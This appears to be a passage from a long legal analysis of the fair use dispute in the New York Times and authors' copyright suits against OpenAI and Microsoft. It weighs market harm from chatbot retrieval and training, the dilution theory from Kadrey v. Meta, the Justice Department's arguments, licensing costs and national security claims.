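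Microsoft's evidence is more about copying than traffic. According to The Verge's *Microsoft says virtually nobody was grabbing NYT articles through its chatbot*, Microsoft gave the news publishers' expert 8.2 million Copilot conversations, selected for keywords that suggested use of the plaintiffs' websites. Such a sample should contain far more copying than Copilot conversations in general. Microsoft says Copilot rarely reproduces even whole sentences from news articles. If so, that is strong evidence against harm as the department defines it, but it does little to rule out harm as the Times defines it, because a chatbot can satisfy a reader without repeating a sentence.

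### When a chatbot fetches today's article

Much of the evidence about clicks concerns live retrieval, also called grounding, which happens long after training. In OpenAI's version, called Browse, ChatGPT searches Bing, picks promising pages and writes an answer with links. PPC Land describes an exchange from September 2024 in which a user asked when Hurricane Helene would reach land. The user probably needed the answer within hours.

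Retrieval is much more likely than training to keep a reader from visiting a newspaper's site. It copies a current article when the article is most valuable, because a user wants to know what is in it. The age of the training articles doesn't help OpenAI defend retrieval. Neither does the department's point that training reveals nothing to the public, because retrieval is meant to give a user information.

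Although the department defended only training, half of its reasoning also applies to retrieval. If outputs "lacking in substantial similarity" can never cause the kind of market harm that counts against fair use, then an answer that restates this morning's facts in new words causes no such harm, wherever the chatbot found those facts. OpenAI makes this argument directly about Browse and says that *Google Books* "forecloses" the publishers' claim of harm.

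That is probably right for bare facts, but it may not be for closer summaries, as *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013) suggests. Meltwater collected news stories from the web and sent its customers excerpts, usually including the opening lines. Customers clicked through to fewer than one AP story in a thousand. Denise Cote, a judge in Stein's court, treated this as a sign that Meltwater was replacing the stories rather than helping people find them, and rejected its fair use defence. Her decision doesn't bind Stein, and Meltwater sent verbatim text, which OpenAI says Browse keeps from users. But the decision shows how a judge might use Microsoft's click-through figures.

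OpenAI has a second defence for retrieval, which is that the Times gave implied permission. It lacks this defence for replacing readers in general. OpenAI announced its browsing agent in March 2023 and explained how to block it with robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which pages to leave alone. Times employees discussed the announcement nine days later, but the paper took nearly a year to block the agent. OpenAI argues that it had implied permission during that time. At most, this defence excuses the copies made before the block.

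The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, distinguishes training from retrieval more firmly. Its October brief, which supports neither side, accepts that training was likely fair use but argues that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. This seems the most natural reading of the evidence, since the publishers' proof of substitution is strongest against Copilot and Browse and much weaker against training.

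### Weighing the public benefit

According to Durkin Richer, the department's lawyers wrote that the "creative possibilities and public benefits" of training "far outweigh any competitive harm". Courts have weighed the two before. The Second Circuit said in *MCA v. Wilson* (1981) that courts should balance the public's benefit against the copyright owner's gain, and that less benefit is needed to justify a use that does little harm. The Supreme Court considered public benefits under the fourth factor in *Oracle*.

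According to IPWatchdog, the Justice Department says in its filing that language models help writers, researchers and journalists, and let independent publishers compete with established ones. It also says that Times writers reportedly use AI to develop and edit articles, and that national security officials can use models to draw inferences from facts, including facts that the Times reported. OpenAI gives similar examples, including ChatExplorer, an internal Times tool that runs on OpenAI's models.

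The benefits are very large, but they are hard to connect to the copying of these articles. In *Oracle* the justices asked about the benefits that the copying itself would produce. A researcher who uses ChatGPT to debug code benefits from the model as a whole, and perhaps hardly at all from a 1974 story about a council meeting. The department can answer that the whole collection matters even if no single article does, as developers argue under the third factor. That's fair, but then the court should also count the harm to everyone whose work is in the collection.

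The examples from journalism are weaker than they look, because a newspaper that benefits from using a product can still lose readers to it. The department said that models help small publishers, but two of the five news plaintiffs, The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting, are non-profit newsrooms much smaller than the Times.

*Hachette* is the main authority for the view that a use's benefits to the public don't cancel its harm to the market. The Archive's free digital books helped readers, and the Second Circuit acknowledged the value of access, but it ruled against the Archive. It reasoned that authors and publishers who can't earn money from their work will produce less of it, which eventually hurts the public too. Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade association, makes the same point against the department, saying that copyright "protects the incentive for original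 creation".

An internal Microsoft document supports this argument better than anything the publishers wrote. The document, quoted by Koebler, warned that the company's AI content strategy had started a "doom loop" that would hurt both its models and the web, because the product threatened the businesses that supplied its content. If that is right, some of the harm to newspapers will also hurt ChatGPT's users later, and Stein would have to count it both as a harm to newspapers and as a reduction in the benefit to users. But this is only a prediction, and Goldfarb's study gives no sign that the Times is losing readers yet.

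Graham James, a spokesperson for the Times, rejected the choice between benefit and harm. He told the Associated Press that "both AI and creators can thrive" if AI companies pay for what they use. On that view, the public benefits of language models don't justify copying without payment, because the public could have the same models if the companies paid. The department's answer depends on its claim that only the largest companies could afford the licences.

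## Whether competing works that copy nothing count as harm

Under the department's test, a ChatGPT answer that copies no protected expression can't cause market harm that counts in the fair use analysis, however many readers it takes from an article. The opposing theory, called market dilution, is that such an answer can sometimes cause that harm. The theory comes mainly from two 2025 documents, a Copyright Office report and Judge Chhabria's opinion in *Kadrey v. Meta*, and the department attacked both.

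### The case for counting dilution

The Copyright Office published its report on AI training in May 2025. The Office admitted that dilution was "uncharted territory" but pointed to the statute, which tells courts to consider the "effect" of a use on the potential market and doesn't limit the kind of effect. In the central passage, quoted in *US Copyright Office draft on AI training is sparking controversy*, the Office feared that the speed and scale of AI systems would dilute the markets for "works of the same kind as in their training data". Authors would face more competition for sales, and readers would have more trouble finding their books.

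The Office gave the example that if thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones that the model trained on. The Office also thought that imitating an author's style might hurt the market for her books even if no output was substantially similar to any of them. Mondaq's *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training* observed that neither idea appears in controlling case law or in the Copyright Act.

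Chhabria developed the theory a month later, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). He considered the incentive to create copyright's main concern, and wrote that fair use typically doesn't excuse copying that significantly reduces what authors can earn. He reasoned that a language model lets one person produce a book with a tiny fraction of the usual time and creativity, so a company that trains a model on copyrighted books is building something that can flood the market for those same books. He answered the objection that only copies can substitute for an original by writing that "indirect substitution is still substitution", as when someone buys a romance novel generated by a model instead of one written by a person.

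He expected the damage to be uneven. Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate* would probably keep its readers, while less famous biographies of Lyndon Johnson would lose some. Agatha Christie's books would still sell, but AI-generated mysteries might keep "the next Agatha Christie" from getting noticed.

Chhabria proposed to hold against developers only the extra competition that comes from training on copyrighted text. He compared the present market with one in which developers had trained only on text free of copyright. Models in that market could also write novels, but presumably worse ones. He used the same reasoning to distinguish *Sega* and *Connectix*, in which companies copied software to build competing products and won. He wrote that those products didn't benefit from the creative expression the companies had copied, whereas a language model writes better because it trained on other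 people's expression.

He conceded that dilution had "never made a difference in a case before". Earlier cases usually involved a single later work or a digital tool. A single work could take few sales from the original just by being somewhat similar, and the tools at most showed people the originals. He thought courts should adapt to a technology that can generate "literally millions of secondary works", and he predicted that dilution would often decide the fair use question in plaintiffs' favor.

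### Why Meta still won

The thirteen authors in *Kadrey* barely raised the dilution theory. They didn't mention it in their complaint or in their own motion for summary judgment, and their evidence was one expert's short discussion of reports that AI-generated books were flooding Amazon. An expert for Meta found no discernible effect on sales of the authors' books shortly after the company released Llama 3.

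Chhabria set out what the authors would have needed to show:

- Could Llama write such books, or would it soon be able to?
- Did the books on Amazon compete with these plaintiffs' books in particular?
- How many sales did they take, and would they take more as models improved?
- How would the threat differ if developers couldn't copy the plaintiffs' books?

The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* asked Chhabria to infer harm, as the Second Circuit had in *Hachette*. He replied that the inference in *Hachette* was much shorter. In *Kadrey* he would have had to infer that people would use Llama to write competing books, that buyers would prefer those books to human-written ones, that the plaintiffs would be among the writers who lost sales, and that copyrighted training data had made Llama meaningfully better at writing such books.

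Of these questions, the one about training data may be the hardest to answer, because the ideal evidence would be a comparable model trained without copyrighted books, which would be very expensive to build. Chhabria's opinion is therefore less useful to plaintiffs than its opening pages suggest. He told them they had a potentially winning argument, but few individual authors could meet the burden of proof he described without a great deal of expert help.

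### Dilution and the news

Chhabria thought news articles might be "even more vulnerable" than books. People pick a news article because they want a clear, accurate and concise account of an event. They may care less whether a person wrote it than they would with a novel. He expected a model that could give accurate information about current events to greatly harm the market for print news.

This business prediction is plausible, and the missing clicks from Copilot support it. But it makes a weaker copyright argument than the one about novels, because news readers mostly want the facts, which copyright doesn't protect. Chhabria saw the difficulty and added a footnote saying that news deserves no less protection. But a reader who skips the council story because ChatGPT has already told her the result of the vote was interested in the facts rather than the prose.

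Dilution of current news also depends largely on retrieval, which the department didn't defend. The dilution theory fits a newspaper's longer-lasting work better. Chhabria mentioned gardening books, and the same reasoning would cover recipes, health advice and mattress-buying guides, which a model can write passably from its training alone. That part of the argument may matter more to Ziff Davis than to the Times's newsroom.

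### The government's objections

The department objected, according to Revera, that Chhabria had merged training and output into one continuous use. But his reasoning doesn't really depend on that. Under the statute, courts consider the effect of a use on the market, and a use can affect the market through what other people later do with its product. A court could treat training and output as separate uses and still ask whether training on copyrighted novels had led to more competing novels. The department would then have to explain why that effect doesn't count.

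The department said this theory of harm overlooks substantial similarity, the most basic element of infringement. An author has no claim against a new novel that takes none of her protected expression, so the department doesn't count the sales she loses to it as harm.

The authors can reply that they are suing over the exact copy of their own book that OpenAI made for training, and that they cite the new novels only as damage the copying caused. Still, courts don't count every loss that copying causes. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court excluded sales that a song loses because a parody has made it look ridiculous. The Second Circuit drew similar lines in *Google Books* and *NXIVM*. These decisions bind Stein and favour the department. Chhabria would answer that the harm does come from expression, because the model learned to write from it. The closest question in this part of the case is probably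 whether a benefit drawn from expression counts when no reader receives the expression.

The department also argued that competition within a genre can't be a copyright injury because a genre is, in the words Sag quotes, "an uncopyrightable idea or method of expression". No one can own a genre, and Chhabria never suggested that a novelist could stop others from writing romances. But measuring harm by genre does weaken the connection between one author's book and her loss.

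Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 romance novels, and books that people generate with it take a fifth of those novels' sales. If the company had left out any one novel, the model would have been just as good and that novel's author would have lost just as many sales. In his October brief, Sag calls individual rights "a poor fit" for such "speculative collective harms". He also cites a 2026 study by Zheng Dai and David Gifford, *Outputs of Generative Diffusion Models Are Often Unattributable*, about a type of model used mostly for images. If text models are similar, an author could rarely show that her own book had produced a competitor.

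Chhabria got around this by relying on a passage in *Campbell* under which courts consider what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread. Developers are in a weak position to object to collective reasoning, since they use it themselves to justify copying whole books.

The department's claim that Chhabria adopted the theory "without the benefit of briefing" is only partly fair. The *Kadrey* plaintiffs had hardly argued it, but Meta and a group of law professors had argued against it, and Chhabria cited the professors' brief before rejecting their view. The department's better point was that he cited no authority for the theory. Sag adds that the discussion was dicta, meaning remarks the judge didn't need for his ruling, since Meta won anyway. The plaintiffs have since asked to appeal the ruling early, which Meta (2026) opposed in June. Stein will have ample briefing on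 the theory, since at least 44 of the 56 amici in his case addressed dilution, according to Kang (2026) in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

The department concluded that if this technology calls for new copyright principles, Congress should write them. Trademark law offers a good precedent. Lee (2025), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, pointed out that dilution is a trademark concept, and that federal law recognised it only after Congress passed an amendment in 1995 to protect famous marks. But it is odd to insist on waiting for Congress when the question is fair use. Lee also quotes the 1976 House report on the Copyright Act, in which the committee had "no disposition to freeze the doctrine in the statute", especially while technology was changing quickly. The department was also asking Stein to settle a new question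 about training in OpenAI's favour without waiting for Congress. It is hard to see why judges could apply fair use to a new kind of copying but not consider a new kind of harm from it.

### Joan Didion's typing

The department gave the example of the American writer Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. It suggested that Chhabria's logic would treat her typing and her later writing as a single use. Because her books competed with Hemingway's, she would then have owed him money every time she published.

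The example is better than the usual comparison with reading, because typing out a story is literal copying. Didion copied protected expression, learned from it and sold work to some of the same readers, and hardly anyone would say that her books harmed Hemingway's copyright. So competition can't count as harm just because the competitor copied the work and learned from it.

Chhabria, however, looked for a substantial effect on the market, and he wrote that one similar work would rarely have an indirect effect large enough to matter. Didion published about twenty books in six decades, so under his reasoning she would have owed Hemingway nothing.

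Chhabria had already answered a similar comparison, which Judge Alsup made in *Bartz*. Alsup dismissed the worry about competing works by saying that "training schoolchildren to write well" could also produce an explosion of them. Chhabria replied that teaching children is "not remotely like" building a product that one person can use to generate countless competing works. He called the analogy "inapt" and said it was no reason for "blowing off the most important factor" in fair use.

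His reply also applies to Didion. She learned slowly and for herself, and she couldn't sell her ability to anyone else. A developer, however, sells access to its model, and each customer can use it to write. OpenAI says that more than a billion people use its models every week, though presumably most don't use them to write novels.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* makes a different objection to comparing training with human learning. Fair use doesn't excuse all the copying people do to learn. A student can't copy every book in a library, and has to buy or borrow lawful copies. People also retain only imperfect impressions of what they read, while training involves perfect copies and produces a model that can create "at superhuman speed and scale". The requirement to use lawful copies is a good argument against training on pirated books, but it has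 little to do with dilution. The Office's point about speed and scale is relevant to dilution, and there it agrees with Chhabria.

The department's supporters can respond that greater numbers only multiply a harm that already exists. If one novel that copies nothing does Hemingway no legal injury, neither do a million. Chhabria assumed instead that each does a small injury, which courts could ignore when there were few such novels. The Didion example doesn't show which view is right, because she wouldn't be liable under either.

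Suppose a national writing school had photocopied Hemingway's stories for a million pupils. A court would count lost sales of the books those pupils would otherwise have bought. It would be unlikely to count sales that Hemingway lost years later to novels the pupils wrote. This supports the department's view that large numbers don't turn ordinary competition into a copyright injury. But the pupils would still need years to write their novels, and Chhabria could fairly reply that no school has ever supplied a market as quickly as AI can.

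### Lee's constitutional argument

The department relied on Edward Lee's article *Copyright Dilution Under Constitutional Scrutiny* for its point about genre. The article was announced in March on his blog, Chat GPT Is Eating the World, in the post *New Paper* (2026). Lee argues that a court couldn't adopt the dilution theory because it would violate the Constitution in two ways.

The Constitution lets Congress give authors exclusive rights in "their respective writings", which include a romance novel but not the romance genre. Lee concludes that no author can have rights over the genre, and that a court must not create similar rights by treating other people's noninfringing novels as harm to an author's own. In his testimony he called the theory that such novels count as harm "a species of mutant copyright law", a phrase he borrowed from Justice Antonin Scalia.

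His other argument concerns free speech. The Supreme Court has usually seen little conflict between copyright and the First Amendment, partly because copyright leaves ideas free for anyone to use and allows fair use. Lee says the dilution theory would change both limits, so a court would have to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. The government would need a compelling interest, and speculative harm isn't one. He notes that Chhabria, the only federal judge to embrace the theory, found only speculation in the case before him. Lee also thinks the theory discriminates against people who write with AI. He told the senators that a court can't treat a true statement as defamation because someone used AI to write it, and he thinks noninfringing expression deserves the same protection.

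The first argument usefully shows how far the theory could reach, but it proves less than Lee claims. Authors who plead dilution are suing over copies of their own writings, so they are asserting a right that the Constitution allows. The generated novels would affect only whether the developer has a defence.

The free speech argument has a similar weakness. A ruling based on dilution would apply to the developer's copying, and people could still publish whatever a model had helped them write. Lee expects the ruling to make the models illegal, which would burden their users. Chhabria expected developers to pay for licences and carry on, so users might only have to pay more. The charge of viewpoint discrimination seems weakest, since people can use a model to argue for any view, including that nobody should use models. Judges also prefer to avoid constitutional questions when they can, and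 Stein could reject dilution without reaching one by reading the fourth factor as the department does.

Lee told the Senate that training itself might be unfair if the model routinely produces infringing outputs. He also said that work generated in a particular artist's style may copy protected elements, in which case the artist should sue over that work. This addresses part of the Copyright Office's concern about imitation, but it doesn't help an artist when the imitation copies only her style.

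### Sag's narrower category and the other outside briefs

Chhabria took the terms "direct" and "indirect" substitution from a 2024 article by Sag, and noted that Sag opposed counting the indirect kind as harm. In his October brief, Sag still rejects dilution but allows for "indirect expressive substitution". "Expressive" probably means that an author would have to lose readers because the outputs offered what was distinctive in her own writing, not just because they added to the supply of books in her genre. One example might be a company that trained a model on one columnist's work and sold new columns in her voice, even if no single column was close enough to infringe. OpenAI's general models are much harder to fit into this category, which the department's test excludes entirely.

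Of the 56 outside briefs, 29 support the plaintiffs, 19 support the companies and eight support neither side. Dilution drew more comment than any issue except licensing. Kang quotes both sides in her survey, which she wrote for Authors Alliance, one of the groups that oppose the dilution theory. The Association of American Publishers warned that its members could lose revenue and "market visibility" to a flood of AI-generated books built on the members' own books. Unions in the creative and entertainment industries quoted an early OpenAI employee, who predicted that as the models improved, genre fiction authors would worry more "about us substituting for them on Amazon".

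That prediction is good evidence that someone at OpenAI expected its models to take sales from novelists. It can't show that copyright protects those sales, which the other camp disputes. Authors Alliance called dilution "ordinary competition" and said that the fourth factor covers substitutes for protected expression, "not new works that compete for the same readers". The Electronic Frontier Foundation gave the example of Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* romances. If readers buy noninfringing AI-assisted romances instead of hers, it wrote, Quinn "has no right under copyright law to prevent these competing books" from going on sale.

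The Foundation is correct about that, but the dilution theory wouldn't give Quinn such a right. It would help her win a claim against the company that copied her novels to train the model, but the competing books could stay on sale. She is also an unlikely victim, since Chhabria expected famous authors to lose the least. The Foundation's argument would be harder to make about a little-known romance writer.

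Authors Alliance had a better argument about later cases, telling Stein that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it." Chhabria distinguished language models by their scale, but he didn't say how many competing works are too many, and a later court could apply his reasoning to a tool that helps people write only slightly faster. Authors often build on other people's books, so such a rule could be used against some of them. Albanese (2026) reported in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that Lee had also filed a brief, written with the copyright scholar Rebecca Tushnet.

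### The study that Stein struck

Unlike the *Kadrey* plaintiffs, the book authors in New York had a study suggesting that AI books were displacing human-written ones. On 23 September OpenAI moved to strike it, alleging that the plaintiffs' lawyers had paid for it without disclosing this. In a one-paragraph order on 6 October, Stein struck a supplemental report by the authors' expert Michael Lasinski and barred the authors from relying on the study, according to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026).

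Albanese gives a slightly different account of OpenAI's complaint, that the study's author failed to disclose a conflict of interest over funding. The author denies any conflict, but the plaintiffs didn't oppose the motion.

Stein's order doesn't mean he found the study wrong or rejected dilution as a legal theory. Undisclosed funding would be a good reason to examine a study's methods closely, but it wouldn't show that AI books have no effect on human authors' sales. The plaintiffs may have stayed silent because they thought the study was indefensible, or because they preferred to lose it quickly and avoid weeks of argument about their own lawyers.

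Losing this evidence could still hurt the authors' case. If Stein accepted dilution and also followed Chhabria's approach to proof, the authors would need other evidence to counter OpenAI's. Under that approach, even with a sound study of displacement, they would still have had to show that people wrote the competing books with OpenAI's models, and that those models would have produced worse books without training on the copyrighted ones. The authors would do better if Stein inferred harm, as the Second Circuit did in *Hachette*.

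## Licence fees, competition and national security

The plaintiffs also claim that they lost licence fees, a loss that doesn't depend on readers. OpenAI could have paid them for permission to train on their work, as it pays the Associated Press. The department replied mostly with policy arguments about how licensing would affect the AI industry and the country.

### When an unpaid fee counts as harm

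Everyone who relies on fair use has copied something without paying. If the missing fee always counted as market harm, the fourth factor would weigh against all of them. The reasoning would also be circular, because an owner loses a fee only if she had a right to charge it, which she has only if the use isn't fair.

The Second Circuit's answer comes from *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a 1994 case about an oil company's photocopying. The trial focused on eight articles that one Texaco scientist had copied for his files. By then publishers were selling photocopying licences through the Copyright Clearance Center, a central agency set up for the purpose. The majority counted the lost fees as harm to the publishers, but only because they came from a market that was "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". It thought copying without payment is less fair when there is an easy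 way to pay. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, partly because he thought this reasoning was still circular, since companies would buy the licences only if courts had already ruled that they needed them.

Under *Texaco*, not every lost licence fee counts against fair use. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court said that the relevant markets are those creators would "in general develop or license others to develop", which excludes parody because few authors would license an attack on their own work. The Second Circuit has extended this exclusion to other transformative uses. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a publisher couldn't agree on a licence price for concert posters and printed small images of them anyway in an illustrated history of the Grateful Dead. The court found the use transformative and refused to count the lost fee, even though the publisher had paid other owners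 for images in the same book.

That case helps OpenAI a lot, because it means OpenAI can pay one publisher without admitting that the law requires it to pay the rest. Sag cites it in his October brief for the rule that copyright owners can't control markets for transformative uses. He also cites *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998), as does the Copyright Alliance on the other side. In *Castle Rock*, the Second Circuit repeated the rule but decided against a quiz book about the television comedy *Seinfeld* because it didn't think the book was transformative enough.

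The licensing question therefore depends mostly on the first factor. Alsup and Chhabria found training highly transformative and disregarded the fees, and Stein will probably disregard them too if he makes the same finding. If he finds training only somewhat transformative, he could count the fees, as the Second Circuit did in *TVEyes*. Bibas went further in *ROSS* and counted harm to a potential market for AI training data.

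### What the existing licences show

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have signed content licensing agreements worth hundreds of millions of dollars since mid-2023, according to Sag's *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, a summary of an article from November 2025. The sellers include Axel Springer, News Corp, Condé Nast, Hearst and Reddit. The Times has also licensed its work to Amazon.

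The publishers' fullest account of this market is in the Association of American Publishers' *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026), which the association and two other trade groups filed in a California case against the AI company Databricks. The groups list agreements with more than a dozen AI companies and say the market is far from the "theoretical" kind that makes the argument circular. They also cite the collective licences for AI systems that the Copyright Clearance Center now sells. The same agency's photocopying licences helped the publishers win *Texaco* in 1994.

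Sag argues that a licence bought to get access to material, or to avoid the risk of a lawsuit, doesn't prove there is a wider market for permission to train. A developer might pay the Associated Press for a clean archive and a live feed even if it were certain that training was fair use. The publishers' list of deals partly supports him, because it mixes training licences with licences for AI search and for retrieving current articles. Their estimate that the "AI training market for licensing" is worth $7.47 billion is weaker evidence still, because it comes from a market forecast for training datasets of every kind, including images and audio for carmakers and hospitals.

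Shah (2026), in *Ziff Davis CEO*, an opinion piece by the head of one of the news plaintiffs, observes that AI companies routinely pay for data they can't scrape. This is evidence, as he argues, that they can afford licences. It also fits Sag's distinction rather well, because it suggests that they are paying for access. Shah predicts that without a licensing framework publishers will put more of their work behind paywalls, which would leave the public with less to read on the open web. A paywall also can't protect articles that the companies copied years ago.

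Sag does accept that courts should protect one market, the market for lawful copies, which is why he treats piracy as a fourth-factor issue. He notes in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that publishers generally weren't selling digital collections for this purpose at the time, so Stein would have to decide whether buying and scanning millions of printed books was a realistic alternative. That question matters more to the book authors than to newspapers whose articles were on the web.

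### The oligopoly argument

The department's competition argument goes roughly like this:

1. If training isn't fair use, developers will have to buy licences.
2. Only the largest technology companies "might have the capital necessary" to pay for them.
3. Those companies will then have an oligopoly on training, meaning that a handful of firms control the market.
4. Most of the fees will go to established publishers, because they have published the most text.

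The lawyers described the fees as "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies". They contrasted this with the ways models can help small publishers, such as illustrating an article without a photographer or sending readers to dissenting sources.

Techdirt, which has argued for broad fair use for decades and is critical of this Justice Department, calls the competition argument "the whole ballgame". Its editor, Mike Masnick, thinks a ruling against fair use would entrench the big AI companies that some of its supporters want to punish. It would also wipe out smaller rivals, he argues, above all the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

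In a footnote, however, the department said it "takes no position" on whether licensing would be "financially or logistically feasible". It also acknowledged that both mainstream and independent publishers "could enter (and have entered)" into agreements. Shah quotes the footnote and asks, "where exactly is the difficulty?" In Fischer and Flynn's summary, he complains that the government's argument is muddled.

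The footnote doesn't quite contradict the main text, because licensing might be easy for OpenAI and impossible for a start-up, and the department said only that smaller firms "might" lack the money. But which firms can afford the fees is a question of financial feasibility, and the department takes no position on that, so it has given Stein no reason to accept the second step. The lawyers may have written the footnote because they didn't need the point, since under *Bill Graham Archives* a transformative use is fair whether or not a licence is on sale. They would also have found it hard to call licensing impractical when OpenAI has bought so many licences.

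The word "subsidies" also assumes that newspapers have no right to charge for training, and Stein still has to decide whether they do. If a newspaper owns that right, the fee it collects isn't a subsidy.

### What the fees would cost

Neither the department nor Shah calculated the fees as a share of a developer's budget. According to PayAuthors, though, the news plaintiffs told Stein in their September response that the fees are small compared with what developers spend. Shah writes that OpenAI has told investors it expects to spend $750 billion on computing by 2030. If that covers the five years from 2026 to 2030, the average is roughly $150 billion a year, with less in the early years.

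The prices of licences are less certain. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon pays the Times $20 million to $25 million a year, and that News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year. News Corp's later deal with Meta is worth $150 million. The table counts all of it in one year, which makes the cost look as high as possible. The table also uses an invented computing budget of $50 million a year for the small developer.

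| Annual licence bill | Share of $150 billion | Share of $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| The Times, at Amazon's top price: $25 million | 0.02% | 50% |
| News Corp, at OpenAI's price: $50 million | 0.03% | 100% |
| News Corp, at Meta's price: $150 million | 0.1% | 300% |
| Shah's figure for US music royalties: $20 billion | 13% | 40,000% |

The news plaintiffs are clearly right about OpenAI. Even a hundred licences at the price it pays News Corp would cost $5 billion a year, about 3% of its average annual computing bill. But Shah goes too far when he says that payments to news publishers on the scale of music royalties would be "a rounding error". He compares a yearly sum, $20 billion, with a total that runs to 2030. Several developers would share that sum, but even a quarter of it would be a noticeable cost for one company.

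The right-hand column supports the department only if a small developer would pay the same price as Amazon or Meta, which it probably wouldn't. A publisher has little reason to quote a price that nobody in the market can pay, and the publishers' trade groups suggest charging customers according to use. If every developer paid 1% of its computing budget, OpenAI would owe $1.5 billion and the small developer $500,000, and neither would gain much of an advantage over the other. ASCAP and BMI, the two largest US agencies that collect royalties for songwriters, already do something similar. They charge most radio stations a share of revenue, so a small station pays far less than a large one.

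Shah cites ASCAP and BMI as proof that licensing works, but they also show the risk to competition. The Justice Department has kept both under antitrust decrees since 1941, and the decrees require them to license anyone who asks, at a rate a federal judge can review. News publishers have no such duty, so one could refuse to license a small developer or sell exclusive rights to a large one. No pricing formula would help the firm that was shut out. Shah himself mentions companies that gather training data and sell it exclusively to the leading labs.

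Masnick's argument is strongest for open-weight developers, who earn nothing directly from a model they give away and can't count how often people use it. A fee based on revenue or use would therefore bring in almost nothing, and a flat fee might stop them altogether.

Shah replies that the cost of computing already keeps all but a few firms out of the market, so start-ups build on other companies' models. That is largely true of the most advanced models, but it is little help to a university or small company that trains modest models for special purposes, and high computing costs are a poor reason to add another barrier.

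The Open Markets Institute, a pro-competition think tank, told Stein that OpenAI's unlicensed copying is itself a competition problem, Kang reports. Its argument is more persuasive for competition between developers and publishers, since publishers pay reporters to produce the text and developers don't. Among developers, one that pays for text does have higher costs than one that takes it, but that disadvantage would mostly disappear after a ruling that training is fair use, because every developer could then take the text.

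### Licensing the whole web

Sag's objection differs from the department's. He thinks the money is a secondary problem and that getting permission for a training set drawn from the whole internet is "literally impossible".

His reason is a mismatch between the value of the collection and the value of any one work in it. Suppose a developer would pay $1 billion to use a billion web pages, which is a dollar a page. If it costs $5 to find the owner of a page, agree terms and send the money, the developer would spend $5 billion on paperwork to hand out $1 billion. The Times is a very different case. At $25 million a year for the roughly six million articles it asserts in this lawsuit, the price is about $4 an article, and one contract covers them all. (Amazon also gets new articles, so the real price per article is lower.)

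Sag thinks people misunderstand ASCAP, since paying a few million people is, he writes, nothing like paying "hundreds of millions or billions of creators". The new licensing platforms that Shah lists, such as Cloudflare's and Tollbit's, should reduce the cost per page for websites that sign up. But they can't do much to license work whose author is hard to identify, such as a 2009 forum post written under a false name.

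The plaintiffs can answer that nobody has asked OpenAI to license the whole web. They are professional publishers and authors with registered copyrights, and developers have already reached agreements with such people. The Copyright Office's 2025 report took roughly this approach. It said that unlicensed copying should count against the developer where licences for training are available, but that there is no market to harm where the obstacles to licensing are insurmountable. This follows from *Texaco*, and it seems the best answer to Sag's point about scale, although it does not answer his argument about transformative markets.

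It would also make the law favour the "legacy media outlets" that the department complained about, because large, well-organised owners would get paid while everyone else's writing would be free to use. Copyright protects a forum post as much as a newspaper article, but the two already differ in practice, because American authors have to register a work before they can sue over it and very few people register what they post online.

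### National security

The Justice Department wrote that rules making it harder to build a strong AI industry "threaten national security" and help "foreign adversaries who are not so encumbered" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*). According to Waldvogel, Associate Attorney General Woodward wrote on social media that the administration would never let the country fall behind its adversaries because of a "plainly incorrect understanding of copyright law".

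Few people deny that AI matters to national security. Shah concedes that a Chinese developer is unlikely to pay the Times, but asks whether Americans should give up their respect for intellectual property because their adversaries have. Kint argues that the ends can't justify the means, and that ambition isn't a defence to harmful copying.

A more practical objection is that licence fees are unlikely to decide a contest with China if they add 1%, or even 3%, to what OpenAI spends on computing. Chips and electricity cost far more. The same argument would also let American companies use chip designs without paying, because foreign rivals may use stolen ones, and few people would accept that.

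The comparison with other countries is also less simple than the department made it. Constantin points out that the European Union's AI Act applies its copyright duties to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever it trained the model. A Chinese company that wants European customers has the same duties. But Japan and Singapore, both friendly countries, have laws that permit much of this copying. A developer facing large fees in the United States might move its training to one of them, which is probably a more realistic worry than losing an arms race because of licence fees.

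Damages for past copying could harm OpenAI far more than future licence fees. At the maximum of $150,000 per article, the news plaintiffs' 6.3 million articles would come to $945 billion, more than OpenAI expects to spend on computing by 2030. A court is very unlikely to award anything like that. But if the government is worried about the industry, it has more reason to worry about damages, or an order to destroy a model, than about fees. It could have asked Stein to consider security when he chooses a remedy, since judges weigh the public interest before they grant an injunction.

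Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, a copyright owner can't stop a contractor from copying a work for the United States with the government's authorisation, but can sue the government for compensation. Although the statute doesn't cover ChatGPT's ordinary business, it shows that Congress chose to have owners paid when it considered the government's own need to copy their work.

Masnick, though he wants OpenAI to win, calls the security argument "pretty weak" and unnecessary, because the fair use analysis doesn't need it.

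### What a court can weigh

Under Section 107, the factors a court considers "shall include" the four listed, so Stein may consider others. He still has to tie whatever he considers to the purpose of copyright.

The licensing market belongs in his analysis, subject to the rule about transformative uses. He can examine what the existing agreements cover, what they cost and whether OpenAI could have bought the same rights from these plaintiffs.

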